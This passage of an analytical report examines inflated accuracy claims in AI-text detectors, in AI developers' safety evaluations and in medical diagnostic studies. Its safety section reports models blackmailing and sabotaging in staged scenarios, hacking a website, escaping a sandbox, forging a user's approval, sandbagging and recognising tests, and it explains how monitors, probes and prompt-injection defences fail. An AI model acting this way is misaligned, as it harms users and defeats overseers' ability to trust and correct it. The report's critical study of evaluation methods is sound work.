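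Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that critics get little reward. One researcher discovered that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival, but described the error only on Twitter, saying that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. In another case, a published critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is anecdotal, and short critiques would probably get fewer citations than famous papers under any system. They also mention that a critical re-examination of reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues won an award.

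They propose a separate track with its own peer review, perhaps starting with a pilot. Researchers could challenge other people's papers or their own, and researchers whose work is criticised could take part in the review. Conferences would link each accepted critique to the original paper. Reviewers would reject quibbles and give most credit to critiques that change widely held beliefs.

Critics of the idea could reply that important refutations already get into the main conference, as the award shows. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under attack, and that some are connected to its authors. The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. One paper attacking a method for making image classifiers more robust had to revise its claims because of errors in its own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues think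 strict review and a right of reply would limit both problems. Staffing could be harder, because a new track would need some of the same qualified reviewers who they say are already in short supply.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track and has since adopted a narrower measure. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, will become an official track at the conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. The organisers concede that the field's focus on novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and they consider a careful study that fails to reproduce a result as valuable as one that confirms it.

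NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. A journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, must accept each paper first, and the papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. They must concern work published since 2025, which rules out a study of an older detection benchmark such as *MAGE*. Repeating a study exactly would also miss some problems, because a detector that scores well by finding line breaks would score well again. But the track also welcomes studies that test a published result on new data, which could reveal this flaw.

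Researchers with a negative result have other options. NeurIPS (2026) added a "Negative Results" category to its main track, but set a high bar for originality and significance. Both of its example papers make broad theoretical or scientific points, so a failed test of one detector might not qualify. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) invites papers that expose invalid comparisons. But an outlet alone may not be enough. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that an online journal for such papers had seen little activity in recent years.

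### What vendors gain and lose

Companies that sell detectors don't need reviewers' approval to publish accuracy figures, and they can run tests that nobody else can repeat. Turnitin's main false positive rates, for example, come from its own archive of student papers. Some companies also use contracts to limit what outsiders may publish, which is why Chandra and colleagues couldn't name the commercial deepfake models they tested. The results therefore didn't affect any of those companies' reputations. It is unclear how common such contracts are.

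Buyers can rarely check a detector's accuracy themselves, because they don't know who wrote the material they submit, so the advertised figure may decide the sale. *Recent Trend in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biomedical Publishing* (2023) reports that its researchers chose Originality.ai for its "claimed superior accuracy". They then tested it, which most buyers probably don't do. To measure how much AI text it catches, they used 60 abstracts written by ChatGPT. Even if it caught all 60, it could still miss almost 5% of similar abstracts.

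Vendors can lose business over false accusations, however. Washington State, Waterloo and Vanderbilt all gave up Turnitin's detector, partly out of concern about them. This pressure doesn't depend much on measured accuracy. A university can drop a detector without measuring its error rate on its own students, so even a vendor with a good detector could lose customers.

Vendors also have more reason to avoid false positives than to catch every AI text, because falsely accused students complain, while students who get away with cheating keep quiet. This may be why vendors' advertised false positive rates are often more accurate than their detection rates. Pangram's results in Nakajima and Mizuno's study fit this pattern, but GPTZero's false positive rate in the Chicago study was well above the advertised one.

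Some vendors make outside testing easy by offering APIs, which let other programs use a product automatically. *Synthetic Sources?* tested Pangram and GPTZero this way. Its human texts came from RAID, on which Pangram had already competed, so the test was less independent than it could have been. Visokay and colleagues were stricter when they estimated detectors' error rates, and left out any benchmark that overlapped with a detector's training data. Buyers can't count on regulators to demand this kind of evidence, since the Workado order binds only one company.

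### No count for detectors

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers or vendors in AI detection report inflated figures. Raza collected the most papers, 438, but sorted them by topic and didn't check their scores. Cakiroglu and colleagues came closer in their survey of papers on video detection, but they counted missing checks, and a detector's score can be accurate even if its developers never checked for shortcuts.

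## Do safety evaluations of AI models share these weaknesses?

AI developers usually publish a safety evaluation report, which most call a system card, when they release a model. It covers the model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. Much like a company that sells detectors, the developer designs and runs most of the tests and benefits if they go well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has chapters on the model's training, use inside OpenAI, abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing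 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions have the same arrangement.

Most results in these documents support one of three claims, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Claim | Reassuring result | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard catches harmful requests | High TPR, low FPR | The test requests resemble the training data |
| The model behaves well | Bad behaviour is rare | The model has trained on similar scenarios, or recognises the test |
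| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Low score | The testers didn't try hard enough to get a high one |

### One harmful request in 100,000

A safeguard against misuse is usually a classifier that blocks harmful requests. It is a detector, so the arithmetic for flagged essays applies, but with a far lower base rate. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests, one in 100,000 of them harmful, and the classifier has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones:

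$$\text{PPV} = \frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99% of the flags are wrong, although the classifier is 99.9% accurate. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags to only 1%. If the false positive rate were 0.001%, about half the flags would be right. But by the rule of three, a developer would have to test about 300,000 harmless requests without a false positive to support a rate that low.

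A second check can remove many of the wrong flags. In Anthropic's safeguard against cyberattacks, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines the traffic it flags. If a second check confirmed 95% of the right flags in the example and dismissed 90% of the wrong ones, about 90 right flags and 1,000 wrong ones would remain. The PPV would rise to about 8%, but the safeguard would miss about five more harmful requests.

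A wrong flag usually does less damage here than at a university, where it can lead to a misconduct hearing. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, so a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer. But wrong flags can still interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model might slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

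Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. If all the removed blocks were mistakes, at most about 15% of the original blocks were correct. But some of the removed blocks may have been correct under the old rules and unnecessary under the new ones, just as a university can change the status of polished essays by changing its policy.

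The TPR for single requests is also a poor measure of how well a safeguard stops a determined attacker, who can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated flags on one account would alert the developer.

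Anthropic's published tests cover only part of this calculation. In a test of cyber misuse, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged practically all the harmful examples, a result Anthropic describes as saturated. A test with no room for a higher score can't reveal much about remaining weaknesses. In its chapter on another kind of attack, Anthropic warns that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

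Its evidence on false positives is better than what most detector vendors have, because it comes from real users. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Claude Opus 5's did. The labels depend on the language model's judgment, and a block rate for defensive cyber work isn't the false positive rate across all requests.

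For a separate test on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. Such a sample can show how the classifiers treat suspicious-looking requests, but it excludes any harmful requests the probes did not flag.

### Reading deception from a model's internal states

A probe might also reveal that a model is lying when its text looks honest. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

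Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak for a robust defence. Their judgement is reasonable because, at a false positive rate of 1%, a probe that checked 10 million honest answers would wrongly flag 100,000.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) later found much larger losses on unfamiliar data. It compares probes trained on other material with probes trained on the same kind of material as the test. Two of the three tests come from an insider trading scenario, and the third is about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

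| Test | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Relative to the 0.5 expected from guessing, the probes trained on other data had 86%, 46% and 29% of the advantage of those trained on familiar data. The second column shows that the model's internal states contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers. The probes trained on other data had learned a pattern that didn't carry over, as text classifiers do when the genre changes. A developer can't easily fix this by training on the right data, because nobody has a large, labelled collection of real deception by a new model.

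The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since their probes and training data may differ. But a safety case that cited only AUROCs above 0.96 would mislead readers about how well such probes detect unfamiliar kinds of deception.

### Training on cases like the test

Claims that a model behaves well rest largely on staged situations. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, often playing the user and inventing the results of the model's actions. An AI judge then scored every session on several dozen traits, including traits unrelated to the scenario. Anthropic therefore says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A low fraud score, for example, isn't an estimate of how often the model would help with fraud in actual use.

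Even a comparison can mislead if one of the models has trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied three fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs. The team then trained copies of it on different data:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
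|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test's improved the test result but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate audits. Training on advice conversations worked better in those audits, even though in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Of the models the team compared on an older version of Anthropic's audit, the one trained on advice conversations had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

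Two models that score about 1% on the blackmail test can therefore behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on scenarios like these. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

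The experiments used older models. The separate audits were simulations too, so a good audit score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. The experiments still show that a developer can improve a safety score without a matching improvement in the model, much as a detector's developers can raise a benchmark score by training on the benchmark's formatting.

Small changes to a scenario also affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied more on what it had learned from fiction about AI. They trace the misbehavior itself to another shift in conditions. Almost all of that generation's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models that act on their own.

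### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and two other extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised them at times without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem. According to Kutasov and colleagues, these are the only two released models that trained on similar scenarios, which may have made the tests easier to recognise.

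Newer models recognise tests too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. So far Anthropic has seen "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

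If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour is an average. Let $r$ be the share of scenarios it recognises, $m_{\text{rec}}$ its rate of bad behaviour in those, and $m_{\text{un}}$ its rate in the others:

$$m_{\text{measured}} = r\,m_{\text{rec}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{un}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in them. A measured misbehaviour rate of 1% would mean that it misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise. This assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which they may not be, since the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise.

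Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic examined transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that turns a model's internal states into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model thought the situation was fake, and it then did something forbidden. It might have behaved better if it had believed the situation was real.

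In others, the model behaved well but seemed to have a grader in mind. During a simulated friendship with a dependent user over many months, it kept directing the user towards family, friends and a therapist. The tool described the same conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". Anthropic chose these examples from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

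### What the tests missed

Incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 provide a rough check on their tests. In one, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the hack until a week later. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks to strengthen its internal safeguards.

OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the model was presumably running without them. A test of the product customers use, with all its safeguards, doesn't cover a model running without those safeguards.

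OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. If the test had 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3% despite the result of zero. A test that copies a known incident also can't show whether the model misbehaves in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem with training on familiar scenarios.

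OpenAI also ran a broader test that was closer to real use. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

However, fewer flags don't necessarily mean less misbehaviour. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught only half as much of it, the number of correct flags would halve. OpenAI gives some reason to worry about this, as it found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, part of the apparent improvement may come from missed cases. But Astra also did better than Sol in tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so at least some of the drop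 most likely reflects a real improvement.

Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught its recent incidents. In one incident, a partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) but let it send code to a program outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used this route to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing.

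In its launch announcement for that earlier model, Anthropic had described the level of misaligned behaviour as low. Both statements can be true, because a model can have a low average score and still do something surprising once in thousands of trials. The company rates the sandbox incident as minor because the model didn't hide what it had done or alter anything outside the test. But after other incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

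The card also leaves out two other observations by outside partners, because Anthropic needs the partners' approval to describe them. Anthropic considers both less concerning than the sandbox case, but readers can't check that judgment.

### When a low score is the good news

A detector's developer wants a high score, but a developer trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability wants a low one, so the bias reverses. Testers can get a low score by giving the model little time, poor tools or a badly worded task.

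A high score is hard to dispute. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for the Firefox browser's code engine in 245 of 250 trials, which proves that it can do so under those test conditions. A failure may only show that the testers stopped too early. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

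If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, a single attempt will probably fail, but at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 87% of the time. Reporting the best of many attempts overstates a detector's accuracy, but it is the cautious choice in a test of a dangerous ability. Leaked answers also err on the side of caution in such a test, because they make the model look more dangerous than it is.

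Anthropic's own results show that a model's measured performance depends on how much effort goes into the test. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 out of 16 capability flags in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the test program prompted it to continue after it had stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Anthropic also used older models to look for loopholes in its training environments before training began, but they missed some that newer models later exploited. It has since found that weaker models discover more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and suitable tools and prompts.

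Safeguards can also hide an ability from outside testers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered them, and testers who used Claude Code had to search the logs to see which model had responded. The API returned a refusal by default, which testers could count as a failure. Anthropic avoids this problem in its cyber tests by running Mythos with the safeguards off. For some biology tests, it uses a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse.

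Even careful tests with human experts can understate an ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests the model falls short of the most dangerous level. But the teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic says this didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability. Better software might have raised the scores. In two of the scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

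Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't reached the higher biology threshold, but asks what score would have shown that it had. If a developer doesn't set that score in advance, it can accept a somewhat higher one each time. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision on the AI research threshold, citing the testing organisation METR's estimate that AI is speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That dispute is partly about what the threshold means, so better tests alone wouldn't settle it.

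Developers can also be stricter with alarming results than with reassuring ones. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored in the range for a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible, but the one about simulated people would apply equally to a low score.

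A model might also sandbag. Anthropic had another model review 800 transcripts from its biology and cyber tests, and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. By the rule of three, sandbagging that the reviewer could recognise probably occurred in fewer than 0.4% of such transcripts. The reviewer's miss rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. This doesn't show that any model sandbags on its own initiative, but it makes a clean review weaker evidence than the 800 transcripts suggest.

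### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have a large advantage over universities because they can see how people use their models, while teachers have no comparable record of how students wrote their essays. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. OpenAI says it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools.

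Such logs still don't come with correct labels. Anthropic's 0.01% includes only the cases an automated system found, not those it missed. Developers can have people check flagged cases to estimate how many flags are right, but to find missed cases they would have to search the unflagged traffic, where misbehaviour may be extremely rare.

An evaluation may contain no cases of some harms. A behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 sessions would be absent from a random sample of 4,100 sessions about two-thirds of the time. Finding no cases in that sample would still be compatible with about 7,300 cases in 10 million sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of investigations could measure some rare behaviours well. For catastrophic harm, its *Risk Report* instead relies on a chain of arguments, including the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. A better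 test could correct a wrong detection rate, but nobody can run a similar test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Many safety tests are also deliberately harsher than normal use, so their results can make a model look worse than it is in the field. In one of Anthropic's tests, models faced a login screen but had no password, and every model tried to guess the login details in every run. A separate check for clear misuse of credentials flagged only 0.43% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes. The two figures rely on different definitions and come from different situations, and neither is the rate in ordinary use.

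Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show how much the result depends on the harshness of the test. Anthropic reports these success rates per attempt against Fable 5.1:

| Test | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| External benchmark | 0.1% | – |
| Browsing, attacks designed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
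| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the coding tests, the company Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used for scoring and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The 56.87% is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. Anthropic could have published only the more flattering external benchmark, but it plans to make the harshest test its main one for coding.

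That test also revealed a problem that separate tests of each safeguard could have missed. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The classifiers diverted about 64% of the requests in the test, and all the successful attacks were among these. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier cases. A safeguard against cyber misuse thus seems to have made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection in this test. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

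## Have reporting rules worked in other fields?

Medicine had the same problem with diagnostic tests, such as blood tests and scans, long before AI detectors went on sale. Doctors call a test's true positive rate its sensitivity, and its false positive rate is 1 minus its specificity. Studies of new tests often reported better rates than hospitals could later reproduce. Medical researchers measured how much particular study flaws inflate these rates, wrote a reporting checklist, and counted how many papers followed it. Psychology and drug research have tried stricter rules that apply before a study begins.

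### Testing on the sickest and the healthiest

A new scan can look very accurate when researchers test it on people with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers. Advanced disease is easy to see, so the scan misses few cases. Healthy volunteers rarely have other conditions that resemble the disease, so it also raises few false alarms. Most people who need the scan in a clinic fall between these groups, so the test can overstate how well the scan will work there. This is called spectrum bias, and Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that it also affects early tests of medical AI. A benchmark of untouched human essays and fully AI-written ones has a similar design, because it leaves out human drafts polished with AI.

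Researchers usually measure the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both error rates:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{TPR}/(1-\text{TPR})}{\text{FPR}/(1-\text{FPR})}$$

*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of medical tests. Odds ratios were 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in evaluations that took their sick and healthy subjects from separate groups as in those that tested an ordinary clinical population.

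Tripling the odds ratio doesn't triple accuracy. If a test really has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, its odds ratio is 16. Tripling that to 48 could mean a reported sensitivity of 87% and a false positive rate of 13%, which would understate both error rates by about a third.

*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) repeated the exercise with 487 other studies. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. Only five studies had this design. They covered two tests, and the overestimate was severe for one and much smaller for the other. Another 37 studies also recruited cases and controls separately but used less extreme groups. Their odds ratios were only 1.1 times as high, again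 with a wide interval. The inflation may therefore come mostly from leaving out the difficult cases.

Rutjes and colleagues had firmer evidence for some smaller effects. Odds ratios were 1.5 times as high when researchers didn't enrol every eligible patient in turn, and 1.6 times as high when they used existing data. In an example from Pavlou and colleagues, emergency doctors using ultrasound found 70% of the blood clots in the legs of consecutive patients, while two studies that didn't enrol consecutive patients reported 100%.

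Spectrum bias doesn't always matter much. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies of a genetic test, then dropped the four that included people nobody suspected of having the disease. Overall performance hardly changed, though with five studies left, sensitivity could have been anywhere from 59% to 92%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

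*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic and the University of Michigan team had measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. This is a form of leakage when a doctor has already ordered them for suspected sepsis, so the Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's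 analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition of little clinical use. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

Michigan's result wasn't the model's true field performance either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, with at least one matching the top of Epic's range.

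Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms and that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This time the results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's tests. The old version, running silently alongside, got between 0.65 and 0.84.

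The newer model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different result. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using early scores without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

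By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after a bad result for it was published.

Hospitals found the problem with the first version by testing it, not because of a reporting rule. They could test it because they had the scores and could later work out which patients had developed sepsis. Universities can rarely do the same with students' essays.

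### A checklist for diagnostic tests

Medicine's main reporting rule for such studies is STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. A group of researchers and journal editors published it in 2003 as a list of 25 items, and a 2015 update expanded it to 30. The items include how the researchers chose their patients, whether they set the threshold in advance and how they handled unclear results. STARD doesn't forbid any study design, so researchers may still compare very sick people with very healthy ones as long as they describe what they did.

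More than 200 journals endorse STARD, but Korevaar and Cohen (2015), in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that it had a modest effect on papers. They pooled six comparisons of papers from before and after its launch and found that the later papers reported, on average, 1.4 more of STARD's 25 items. *STARD 2015* gives the confidence interval as 0.7 to 2.2. Most of these comparisons covered only the first few years, so Korevaar and Cohen also looked at papers from 2012.

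Later studies of two radiology journals let us compare encouraging authors to use STARD with requiring it. *European Radiology* began to encourage it in 2017, and *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) scored the journal's papers from 2015 and 2019. *Radiology* had endorsed STARD from the start and made it compulsory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) scored that journal's papers.

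| Papers | Status of STARD | Items reported before | Items reported after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve leading journals | Endorsed by eleven | 11.9 of 25 (2000) | 15.3 of 25 (2012) |
| *European Radiology* | Encouraged from 2017 | 15.1 of 29 (2015) | 16.3 of 29 (2019) |
| *Radiology* | Compulsory from 2016 | 18.0 of 29 (2015) | 19.5 of 29 (2019) |

The figures for *Radiology* are medians and the others are means. Requiring use of the list doesn't seem to have achieved much more than encouraging it, although the *Radiology* paper also reports a gain of 2.2 items, which is probably the difference in means. Even when the list was required, the typical paper left out about a third of the items.

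Reporting might have improved without STARD. The best evidence that STARD helped is in *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, which tracked heart imaging papers year by year. After adjustment for the journals' prestige, compliance was flat until 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. But papers on one of the three imaging methods didn't improve at all, and reporting quality was more strongly associated with a journal's prestige than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

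### Did better reporting lead to better studies?

The items that improved most at *Radiology* were easy for an editor to check. The share of papers with a diagram showing how many patients entered and left the study rose from 38% to 96%. The share that explained how the researchers handled unclear test results fell from 28% to 22%, and the share that explained how they handled missing data fell from 31% to 22%. These declines amount to only a few papers, but reporting on these two items clearly did not improve.

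How a study counts unclear results can change its reported accuracy a lot. In a review of heart scans described by Pavlou and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.93 when the reviewers counted unreadable scans as errors and 0.96 to 0.99 when they treated them in other ways. A paper can therefore include a perfect patient diagram and still omit the detail that most affects its headline figure, such as how it counted unclear results.

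There is also little sign that researchers chose better designs. Studies with separate groups of patients and controls made up 13% of *Radiology*'s papers before the rule and 15% afterwards. At *European Radiology* the share went from 14% to 15%. Studies of existing data, which tend to report higher accuracies, became more common in both journals. Neither analysis compared the reported accuracies, so they can't rule out that the figures became less inflated. They suggest that STARD mainly changed how researchers described their studies.

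A newer version, STARD-AI, covers tests that use AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it puts new emphasis on where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, and whether anyone tested the system on outside data. These details would expose many of the flaws in detection benchmarks. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the extra length may discourage authors. STARD-AI is probably too recent for a useful before-and-after study.

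One early case shows how little following reporting rules can guarantee. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows the core principles of STARD-AI, and it discloses its sample of 25 patients with each of two cancers. Because the groups are equal in size, its positive predictive values apply directly only where the two cancers are equally common. With groups this small, even a perfect score on one group would be compatible with a true error rate of 11%.

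### Rules that apply before the result is known

Authors fill in a checklist like STARD when they already know their results. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. The researchers then don't need a positive result to get published, and they can't quietly change the analysis to get one.

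In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports, according to Lee's summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Sampling error gives the Registered Reports figure a range of about 32% to 56%, so chance can't explain the gap.

Nobody assigned studies to one format or the other at random, although Lee calls this comparison a controlled test. Researchers who expect a negative result have reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. Many early Registered Reports also repeated older studies that people had come to doubt. The hypotheses in Registered Reports may therefore have been less likely to be true.

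A simple calculation shows how far this explanation can go. Let $t$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, $w$ the chance that a study detects a true effect (its power), and $\alpha$ the chance of a false positive. If researchers published everything as planned, then

$$\text{share positive} = t\,w + (1-t)\,\alpha$$

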